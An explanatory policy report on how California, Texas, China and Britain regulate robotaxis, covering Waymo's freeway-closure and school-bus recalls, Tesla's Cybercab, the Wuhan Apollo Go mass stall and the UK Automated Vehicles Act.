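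Meeting them by driving without an incident would be slow. Waymo earlier had one day with incidents about every nine weeks. At the same volume of driving, it would need about 27 weeks without one for 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Staging hundreds of different closures on a test track would be faster, and the DMV could ask how many of those closures the cars had entered. But a track may not reproduce the competing hazards that seem to have led some cars to drive through the cones in May, so some of the evidence will have to come from real freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

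On November 19, Waymo filed a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 cars with the fifth and sixth generations of its system. As of November 30, its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Also on November 19, Waymo filed a recall over intersections where police direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), that recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished its update for the police-directed intersections on November 6.

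### The effect in Arizona, Florida and Texas

The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its only other freeway markets. Road workers in Arizona, Florida and Texas no longer had driverless Waymos driving through their work zones at speed, even though those states' governments had not ordered a stop.

Waymo presented the wider pause as its own decision, made to "evaluate our performance". That is plausible, because in May it had paused freeway rides in several states without any order. But in the autumn it responded to eight incidents with a software update, and it announced a national halt only after California had acted. The order probably brought the halt forward, even if Waymo would eventually have stopped anyway. Because all its cars run the same software, Waymo would also have found it awkward to defend driving in Phoenix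 that a regulator had just called an imminent hazard in San Francisco.

A supporter of lighter rules could object that California's officials in effect set policy for Arizona, whose residents did not elect them. Passengers in Phoenix lost a faster service. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, moving freeway trips into human-driven cars could injure more people than it protects. Nobody outside the company can check this without freeway crash figures.

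The spread of protection from California to Arizona also depended on information that neither state's rules required companies to report. The first six incursions happened in Phoenix, and Arizona requires no incident reports. The federal crash-reporting order probably didn't apply either if the cars hit nothing. Even California's new reporting categories don't cover a driverless car that passes through a closure without crashing or getting stuck. In a statement to Quartz (2026), Waymo said that it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators" after the May incidents. That is to its credit, but a less forthcoming company might have said nothing until a passenger posted a video.

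### Flooded roads and school buses

Waymo found another failure in service that spring. On April 20, an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, describes the defect as a tendency to slow without stopping for such water on faster roads. As in some of the May incursions, the car may have perceived the danger well enough but made the wrong decision.

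Waymo first narrowed the system's operating conditions. It changed its maps and weather restrictions the same day to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. A company that owns its whole fleet can do this within hours, whereas a carmaker has to reach thousands of private owners. But such a restriction works only if the company can predict where the hazard will be. About two weeks after filing the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars entering flooded areas, SFist reports. NHTSA (2026) had told the company to file an amended report once it had a final remedy.

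NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier software fix failed. In late 2025, Waymo updated its cars to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The agency opened the inquiry in November 2026, the same month as the freeway ban.

### How a low crash rate can hide a hazard

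Waymo said the autumn freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries and called them "largely isolated". It described the November recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. During the May pause, it said its cars safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. It also cited its overall crash record.

The 13 incursions should be compared with the number of closed freeway lanes Waymo's cars encountered, which Waymo has not published. At 10,000 construction zones a day, the cars would have passed through about 380,000 between April 11 and May 18, or roughly 29,000 for each incursion. But that total includes zones off the freeway, where the cars travel more slowly and a collision with a worker is less likely to kill.

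The crash record is accurate for what it covers, but it is a poor way to detect this hazard. If all 24 incidents had injured someone, and Waymo's tally had included freeways, its count of injury crashes would have risen from 183 to 207, against 1,024 expected of human drivers, and the advertised reduction would have fallen from 82% to 80%. If all 24 had caused serious injuries, the reduction in those crashes would have fallen from 95% to 53%, an obvious change, but only after at least 24 people had been badly hurt. Waymo's safety committee could act in April because it reviewed every car that entered a closure, whether or not the car hit anyone.

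## Texas added permits after driverless cars arrived

Texas began allowing cars with nobody inside in September 2017. Before 2026, the state had no permit it could suspend when a driverless car behaved dangerously, and it required no reports that would have revealed the problem. It began to require authorization on May 28, 2026. By then, Waymo and Tesla were already running robotaxis in Austin, and Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses there. Most of what the public knows about those violations comes from cameras on the buses.

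### From no permit to a simple one

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205* (2017) let a car drive itself, with or without a person inside, if it could obey traffic law, carried a recording device, met federal standards, was registered and had ordinary insurance. No company had to apply or show anyone that its cars met these conditions. The law also barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules.

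As first filed, the bill would have required companies to keep safety records and send periodic summaries to the state and to NHTSA, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis. The final law still required the recording device but gave the state no regular access to the data.

The House Research Organization's *Specifying requirements for the operation of autonomous vehicles* (2017) summarizes the debate. General Motors and Waymo testified for the bill, and nobody testified against it. Supporters argued that companies had a strong incentive to exceed safety standards to impress consumers. They also said autonomous vehicles had already proved safer than human drivers, but no company had yet driven nearly enough miles to show a lower death rate. Some opponents wanted the market to regulate itself, while others wanted companies to carry more insurance in case a small company could not pay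 for its crashes. The bill passed the House by 137 votes to 1.

Eight years later, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* required companies to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. A company must declare that its cars meet the old conditions and can reach a safe stop if the system fails, and certify that it has given the state police agency a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the cars. Once TxDMV verifies that the application is complete, it must approve it. Authorizations have no fee and don't expire, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

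| | 2017 law | 2025 law, enforced from May 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | None | Authorization for commercial service without a human driver |
| Evidence of safety | None | The company's own declarations |
| Regular reports of crashes or miles to TxDMV | None | None |
| Power to stop a company | No permit to withdraw | Suspension or restriction, after a chance to correct the problem |
| City rules | Barred | Barred |

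Texas still does not require authorization for tests with a human driver aboard, so a test like the one Uber ran in Tempe would not need it.

The trade site EVMagz found Tesla on the state's list of authorized operators on the day enforcement began. State records also gave outsiders their first good look at fleet sizes. Parameter, a news site, reported that Waymo had 577 robotaxis in Texas, Avride 317, Nuro 47, Tesla 42 and Zoox 35. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had earlier forecast 1,000 within months.

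### How Texas can withdraw permission

To act against a company on safety grounds, the department must determine that a car is "not in safe operational condition" and endangers the public. That wording fits faulty software better than Arizona's "safe mechanical condition". The law defines endangering the public as driving that has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. The department then sends the company its evidence and gives it a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the company does so and certifies how, the department takes no further action.

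If the company does not, the department issues a decision. The company has 10 days to request a review, and the department has another 10 to complete it. A suspension or restriction takes effect only after that. The company can still ask for a hearing, and if the state doesn't hold one within 60 days, the company gets its authorization back automatically.

The department can suspend an authorization immediately only if the company has failed to keep its paperwork current. It cannot immediately suspend one for dangerous driving. California's DMV took driverless Waymos off the state's freeways within days, but in Texas the freeway rides stopped only because Waymo paused them nationwide (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*).

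When enforcement began, the department also opened a process for the public to complain about serious safety concerns (TxDMV, 2026). It says it is unlikely to act on anything that could not cause serious injury or death. A car that blocks a junction for an hour would probably not qualify, though the department might learn something from many such complaints.

### The cameras on Austin's school buses

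Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A new software version, widely installed in mid-September, changed how they predicted what other road users would do. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive past to clear the path.

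Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, on September 22. The same day, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, prompted by a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before. It had to infer this because there is no crash to report when a car passes a bus without hitting anyone.

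The Atlanta case led the Austin school district to check its own video. The district's assistant police chief said bus drivers had not reported any Waymos, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, also from FOX 7 Austin, reports that the cameras had recorded 19 violations between August 19 and November 14. Under a city ordinance, the registered owner of a car that passes a bus gets the citation in the mail, so Waymo received these citations. The ordinance applied to every car, so Austin could use it to collect evidence about driverless cars even though it could not regulate them.

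Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17. It decided on a formal recall on December 2 and filed it on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

### Whether the fix worked

The district soon concluded that it had not. On November 20 the district said its cameras had recorded seven more violations, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. That was weak evidence, because the latest of the seven happened on November 14, three days before Waymo finished the update.

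Better evidence came later, when School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reported a total of 24 violations by mid-January. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on March 25. Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week before mid-November and about 0.6 a week over the next two months. School holidays explain some of that drop, but the numbers are consistent with a fix that removed one cause and left others.

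Waymo's recall filing also suggests more than one cause. The company linked 12 citations to the software fault, all between September 25 and November 14. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven either had a different cause or were missing from Waymo's count.

One of the January violations involved a human error that the software fix did not address. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on January 12. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

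### How Waymo compares with human drivers at bus stops

Waymo said that its update made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, and it refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The January video gives some evidence that human drivers perform poorly around school buses, since it shows five ordinary passenger cars passing the bus in addition to the Waymo.

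Testing Waymo's claim requires knowing how often its cars meet a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded that number for every car in the fleet, along with video of each incident, records of what the remote staff did, and an explanation of the software's decisions. Refusing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day. Such a request is a powerful way to learn about a failure and needs no permit system, but NHTSA used it only after a news report alerted the agency to the problem.

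Most of the incidents that NHTSA had identified by November 2026, when it began to examine the recall, came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This could be true even if the rate per bus dropped, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix and NHTSA's count may cover a much longer period afterward. The public can't check this because the total is hidden in the filing, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also reports Waymo's statement that it had received no citations since March.

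Texas's new law would probably have added little. It was not yet enforceable when most of the violations happened. If it had been, TxDMV would have needed to argue that passing a school bus was likely to cause serious injury, which seems reasonable when children are crossing. Waymo would then have had time to correct the problem and could have certified the November update as the fix. The law requires the fix to be real, so TxDMV could have reopened the case when violations continued, but it would have learned about them from the school district.

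### What the federal crash order covers

Companies that test in Texas must report some crashes to NHTSA under its 2021 Standing General Order. The order covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists deaths, trips to hospital and airbag deployments among the outcomes that require a report. Hitting a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user also requires a report, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*.

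NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. The changes were modest, and each removed something different:

- **Speed:** Companies no longer have to report the most serious crashes within a day, as Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains. They now have five days.
- **Minor crashes:** Companies can leave out certain crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025).
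- **Duplicates:** A company need not report a crash that another company has already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

Removing duplicates probably improves the data, since Teoh and colleagues had to remove hundreds of repeated records before analyzing the crashes. The slower deadline matters mainly when a company is reluctant to report. After a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on January 28, according to NHTSA (2026). A less cooperative company could have left the agency waiting the full five days while its cars kept driving. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, that the changes did little about companies that underreport.

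Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a report as confidential business information. The narrative is the most useful part for another developer because it can explain what the car was doing and what its software got wrong. Without it, outsiders may still learn that a car hit a cyclist, but not whether the software failed to detect the cyclist or detected him and predicted the wrong path. NHTSA can still read the full report, so confidentiality mostly limits what rivals and researchers can learn.

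### What Tesla's reports can show

Parameter counted 17 incidents involving Tesla's Austin robotaxis in federal reports from July 2025 through April 2026. Outsiders can use these reports to track the number of incidents each month. To judge whether 17 is high, they would also need Tesla's mileage, which neither the federal order nor the Texas law requires the company to publish.

The number of cars gives only a loose upper limit on Tesla's mileage. If Tesla never had more than 42 in service, and they drove day and night at the 25 mph average that Kalra and Paddock assumed, they would have covered about 7.7 million miles in those ten months. The real figure must be much lower. Teoh and colleagues found that 78% of incidents involving driverless vehicles were too minor to report to the police. If the same was true of Tesla's incidents, about four crashes remain to compare with the study's human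 rate of 4.06 per million miles.

| Miles Tesla might have driven | Comparable crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 7.5 | 84% higher |
| 920,000 | 4.1 | About the same |
| 3 million | 1.2 | 69% lower |
| 7.7 million | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The same 17 reports could therefore come from a fleet much worse or much better than human drivers. Even if the mileage were known, four crashes would be too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the rate for human drivers comes from the places where Waymo drove, not just Austin. The reports also leave out any crash that an employee in the car or at a remote station prevented. Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can at least calculate a rate for its cars.

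### A car without a steering wheel

On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified the car as meeting federal safety standards. (Some news stories said that Tesla was deploying about 1,000 of them. That is NHTSA's estimate of how many vehicles the inquiry covers, and far fewer were on the road.)

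American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government checks afterward. Federal standards often assume a human driver, so a carmaker that wants to leave out manual controls can ask NHTSA for an exemption. In 2025 the agency opened its exemption program for automated vehicles to American-made cars, which had been ineligible. But Tesla maintains that the rules on manual controls do not apply to the Cybercab, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026). If Tesla is right, it needs no exemption. NHTSA will consider how far Tesla's certification of the Cybercab depended on that reading.

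Texas had little basis for a separate judgment. On the state's application, a company states that its cars comply with federal standards, and for the Cybercab, Tesla based that statement on its own certification. Tesla was already authorized, and TxDMV lets companies add vehicles to an existing authorization by updating a list. The 2025 law also exempted robotaxis from the state's four-door rule for ride-hailing cars, so the rule did not bar the two-door Cybercab.

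The federal inquiry may establish whether the Cybercab is legal without a steering wheel. Neither that inquiry nor the Texas application involves a driving test, so passengers in Austin could ride in the car before any government had examined how well it drives.

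## The Wuhan robotaxi outage and China's national standard

In Texas, a company can put driverless cars into service by declaring that they meet the law's conditions. In China, a company first needs a city's permission and usually a record of test driving. China's stricter rules did not prevent about 100 driverless cars from stopping in traffic in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, and outsiders still know little about why.

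### City permits under national guidelines

China's ministries for industry, public security and transport issued national rules for road tests in 2021, and cities apply them. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide compiled with the help of language models, describes how the local versions differ. Typically, a company starts with road tests, moves on to trial trips with passengers or goods, and only then charges for rides. In Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong province, a company that wants to charge for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel must first have driven 200,000 km in road tests and 100,000 km in trial service. The total, about 186,000 miles, is nearly twice what California now requires before deployment.

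Some cities also collect data directly from the cars. Shanghai requires a continuous feed to a public platform, so officials there don't have to wait for a company to report a problem. Cities can also suspend a service. According to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, Zhuzhou did so after a robotaxi run by the company Hello hit two pedestrians there in December 2025 and trapped one of them underneath, and police commissioned technical tests of the car.

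Baidu, the Chinese search company, runs the robotaxi service Apollo Go. Wuhan became its largest driverless zone, covering 3,000 square kilometers, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Counts of the fleet there range from hundreds of cars to more than 1,000. Several Apollo Go cars had already stalled and blocked traffic in Wuhan in July 2024, and a map fault interrupted the service the next month.

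### The night of March 31

Wuhan police began receiving calls about stopped Apollo Go cars at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more. Some Chinese accounts give 80 to 100. Some had stopped on ring roads and elevated highways. One driver's dashcam recorded at least 16 stopped cars in 90 minutes.

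Some passengers reached support much faster than others. One rider's car turned a corner and stopped, and a message on its screen said staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, nobody had come. The rider pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, was told there was a network fault, and got out. Another rider pressed the button several times and was cut off each time. That rider had to call more than 20 times to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng.

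Passengers could open the doors, but that was not much help to those surrounded by fast traffic. Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* quotes a passenger who spent more than 90 minutes on an overpass among dump trucks. The passenger eventually reached customer service, where each agent said a specialist was on the way. The company canceled the ride after 10:30 p.m., while the passenger was still on the overpass.

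Police said nobody was injured, but Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, describes at least three crashes. In one, a driver hit a stationary robotaxi after the car ahead swerved around it, leaving him too little time to react. A crash like that could easily have killed someone, so the lack of injuries was probably partly luck.

### How a safe stop became a hazard

The police blamed a system malfunction without explaining it. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), another ifeng article, gives the most specific account. It reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. This fits what the agent told the passenger about a network fault, but neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed it. If Baidu had 1,000 cars in Wuhan, only about one in ten stopped, so either the lost connection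 affected only part of the fleet or many cars were off the road at the time.

Stopping is a defensible choice for a single car that has lost its connection. Nobody can help it remotely if it meets a situation it can't handle, and a stationary car can't run anyone over. Drivers behind it can usually get around it, and the company can send someone to fetch it. But when dozens of cars stop together, they endanger a city's traffic, according to an analysis by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that 김 (2026) summarizes for Korean readers in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*.

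A hypothetical example shows how badly a company can misjudge this risk. Suppose 1,000 cars drive day and night, and each stalls at random once every 1,000 hours, blocking the road for half an hour. On average, half a car is stalled at any moment. The chance of six or more being stalled at once is about 1 in 70,000, so ten recovery crews would seem more than enough. Now suppose one shared fault stops 100 cars together. If each crew needs half an hour per car, the last passenger waits about five hours.

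If the fleet averaged one stall an hour, it would have 8,760 stalls in a year, and the shared fault that evening would add only about 1%. A regulator who looked only at stalls per mile would see nothing wrong. To find the danger, the regulator would have to ask what all the cars depend on and what each car does when that fails.

The right response also depends on the kind of failure. After the Cruise crash, researchers proposed a rule that a car should stay put until a remote worker clears it to move. Under that rule, a disconnected car could wait indefinitely. If its sensors and onboard computer still work, it would usually do better to drive out of the traffic lanes first.

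### The suspension and the permit freeze

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on April 1 that it had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. The next day, the city's transport bureau said it was investigating the cause and would publish its findings.

Three central government agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to carry out full reviews and monitor safety more closely, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story that relies on unnamed sources. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, which kept all companies from adding robotaxis, starting new test projects or entering new cities. Existing services could continue outside Wuhan, and Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said theirs were running normally.

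The freeze held back companies that had done nothing wrong. There was a reasonable case for it, though, because other fleets might have had the same weakness, and a company that cannot expand until a review is finished has a strong reason to cooperate. (Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, but that was to calm protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs.)

The review ended in late June, and permits resumed city by city in July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to the self-driving company Momenta in Shenzhen. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that that permit covers only testing, and that cities must still make their own safety assessments before allowing new trials.

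Residents of Wuhan began seeing Apollo Go cars again in early July, some with safety drivers. By August 3 passengers could order rides in three districts, mostly on simpler suburban roads away from the busy center. FintecDaily reports that people in one district completed trips, while others in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. Running mostly in the suburbs reduces the harm another mass stall would cause, but not the chance of one.

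### What the national standard requires

On July 30, 2026, China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. It takes effect on July 1, 2027, and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. A system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). That is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, to whom Waymo compares its cars.

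The manufacturer must keep a safety file covering the system's whole life. Inspectors review the file and the company's safety management, then confirm the results with tests. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) lists simulation, field and road tests among the requirements during development. New vehicles that do not meet the standard cannot get approval for sale, as Internet Info Agency (2026) explained when the draft was out for comment in June.

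The provision most relevant to Wuhan concerns lost communication. Under the June draft, when a car's connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, the onboard system must respond reasonably by itself and cannot leave the problem to remote staff. The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology.

The outage did not produce the standard. The ministry had already published a draft with the same starting date in February, almost two months earlier. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) links that draft to earlier accidents, some of them fatal. The outage may still have influenced the wording on lost communication. Comparing the February draft with the June one would show whether the drafters added or strengthened that provision after March 31.

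Testing a single car for this fault should be fairly cheap. An inspector can cut the connection on a closed track, away from the public, at highway speed and in several lanes, and see where the car ends up. But the test's usefulness depends on what counts as a "reasonable" response. If stopping in a live lane qualifies, a fleet could pass the test and still block traffic across a city.

Approving one car at a time also cannot show whether a company could rescue 100 of them. Local rules come closer to addressing that problem. Under rules that Shanghai adopted in October 2026, a company testing cars with no safety driver aboard must send someone within 15 minutes to any car that cannot continue. It must also have at least one remote safety officer for every three cars, so 100 stopped cars would have at least 34 officers assigned to them.

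Shanghai also requires a company to suspend its activity if its data stops reaching the city's platform. If the company did this by halting every car on the spot, a platform failure could cause an outage like Wuhan's. The rule needs to give the cars time to finish their trips or park.

### Who learned from the outage

Baidu had still not published the cause, or what it had changed, by early September 2026. The city had promised to release its findings, but FintecDaily mentioned no such release when it reported the service's return in August. Baidu presumably knows what went wrong, and the officials who let the cars return may know too. Other companies may have learned the lesson privately through the national review, though outsiders have no way to check. If they did, China's approach could have spread the lesson faster than an American investigation, which often takes more than a year.

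After the Tempe crash, by contrast, federal investigators published Uber's software faults, even though Arizona had required almost nothing of the company. Chinese officials had much more control over Baidu before and after the outage, yet Baidu's competitors abroad have only a plausible explanation for it from a news site. Strict permit rules and strong powers to stop a company do not inform the public unless someone is also required to publish the findings.

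On August 18 Apollo Go updated its terms to warn passengers that the technology was still in a testing and verification stage. The terms list network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks, which passengers accept by ordering a ride. The warning is honest, but it gives no estimate of how likely another outage is, and it doesn't help the driver behind a stopped car, who never agreed to the terms.

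More information could still come out in court. In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court advised judges that they may order companies to hand over complete driving records when needed to establish the cause of a crash. Someone who crashed into one of the stopped cars could therefore sue and ask for the records.

### Whether San Francisco's lesson could have reached Wuhan

Just over three months before the Wuhan outage, a power cut stranded Waymo's cars across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains why. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind and cars waited in the road for answers.

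| | San Francisco, December 20, 2025 | Wuhan, March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | A power cut that darkened traffic signals | A reported loss of contact with Baidu's cloud |
| What the cars did | Waited for remote staff to confirm | Stopped where they were |
| Company's public explanation | Within three days | None by early September |

Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It could do this because it could still communicate with them. Baidu no longer had that option, if the reported cause of its outage is right. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and announced a software update to make its cars more decisive at dark traffic signals. That update would not have prevented Baidu's outage, because the signals in Wuhan were not the problem.

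Both companies had a safeguard that worked well when one car needed help but failed when many needed it at once, a risk that was already clear from the news. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stranded Waymos were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, and it warned against treating each car as independent. Baidu's engineers could have heeded that warning and asked what would happen if all their own cars lost contact at once. Wuhan's officials could have asked the same question before letting the fleet grow, especially since cars had already stalled there in 2024.

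There is no public evidence about whether anyone in Wuhan asked. Chinese specialists knew about the San Francisco power cut, since one compared it with the Wuhan outage soon after the latter happened, but nobody was required to create a test in China based on the American failure. After the San Francisco power cut, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals and the phone network at the same time, so a company preparing for one would have to plan for both failures together.

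## Britain wrote its law before allowing driverless cars

When Baidu's cars stalled in Wuhan in March 2026, no British city had a driverless taxi service. Britain had long let companies test automated cars on public roads under a code of practice, but only with a safety driver ready to take over. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the subject. Parliament passed a full statute in May 2024, and a permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened two years later.

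### The standard a car must meet

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorize a car to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally in stated places and conditions. The secretary must first publish a statement of safety principles and get both Houses of Parliament to approve it. The principles must be designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall.

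That is a higher standard than average driving, but it is hard to measure. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, defines careful and competent driving through behavior, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. Officials have adapted British driving examiners' framework to assess cars for these behaviors. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for lane-keeping systems: a driver good enough to enter training as an examiner.

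Examiners can test a car's behavior before launch, whereas proving a low death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The department assumes that if each car shows the right behaviors, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That is a big assumption, because a driving test doesn't check abilities that examiners take for granted in people, such as noticing that they have run someone over. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco might well have passed one. For driverless pilots, officials will also audit the company's processes and examine its safety case, which gives them a better chance of finding such a flaw.

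### Who answers for the driving

A company, called the authorized self-driving entity, must be responsible for keeping each authorized car up to the standard. If the car travels with nobody in charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company could hold both roles. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, until the car has signaled them to take over and the time allowed has run out.

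Waymo's school-bus violations in Austin show why the law separates the two roles. The entity would be responsible for the software version that misjudged stopped buses, while the operator would probably be responsible for the remote worker who wrongly told a car that no bus was loading.

The government can suspend an authorization while it investigates a suspected breach. A single traffic offense by the car is sufficient grounds. In Texas, by contrast, a company gets a chance to correct dangerous driving before the state can suspend its authorization.

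### Information, offenses and investigators

The Act lets the government require regular safety reports through later regulations, but does not require them itself. Those regulations could make a company share information with regulators and other businesses, including rival manufacturers. This could overcome the reluctance to share crash data that Sandhaus and colleagues found among American companies. But the Act makes it an offense for anyone who receives the information to pass it on without legal authority or the company's consent. Unless the regulations provide otherwise, the public will mainly see the government's annual report on how the cars are performing.

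Regulations can also require police forces and local authorities to report incidents they learn about. In Austin, outsiders learned of most of the school-bus violations only because the school district happened to have cameras.

The penalties for misleading the regulator are severe. Giving false or misleading safety information carries up to five years in prison, even if the company volunteered it. So does withholding information that the law requires. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The person a company nominates to take responsibility for its information can be guilty along with it, as can senior managers who consent to the offense or connive in it. (Cruise's omission of the dragging from its reports led to a $500,000 criminal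 fine for the company.)

These offenses may discourage companies from volunteering information, because a company can commit a crime by volunteering something misleading but not by withholding something it wasn't required to disclose. Cautious lawyers will notice the difference, so how much companies disclose will depend heavily on how much the regulations require.

The Act also creates inspectors to find the causes of incidents and reduce risk, but they may not assign blame. They can demand records and, usually with a warrant, search premises. They can also investigate an incident that could have caused harm but didn't, which would cover a car driving into a closed freeway lane without hitting anyone.

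The regulations will determine whether the inspectors' reports are public, although inspectors may publish safety information themselves. The separate regulator has a narrower plan for sharing lessons. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* describes a "learning culture" in which the regulator feeds what it learns back to the company concerned, so that company's competitors would need to hear it from the inspectors.

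### The London pilots

On September 3, 2026, Uber and the British self-driving company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London, with a licensed driver in every car. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so the driver remains legally responsible throughout the journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

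| Route | Driver aboard | Legal basis | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tests | Yes | Code of practice | Several companies testing in London |
| Uber and Wayve's paid rides | Yes | TfL's private hire licenses | Up to 15 cars |
| Driverless passenger pilots | No | Special order, official listing, and a permit with TfL's consent | No London operator past the first stage of the permit process by September 4 |
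| Full authorization | Not required for driverless models | Automated Vehicles Act | Due in late 2027 |

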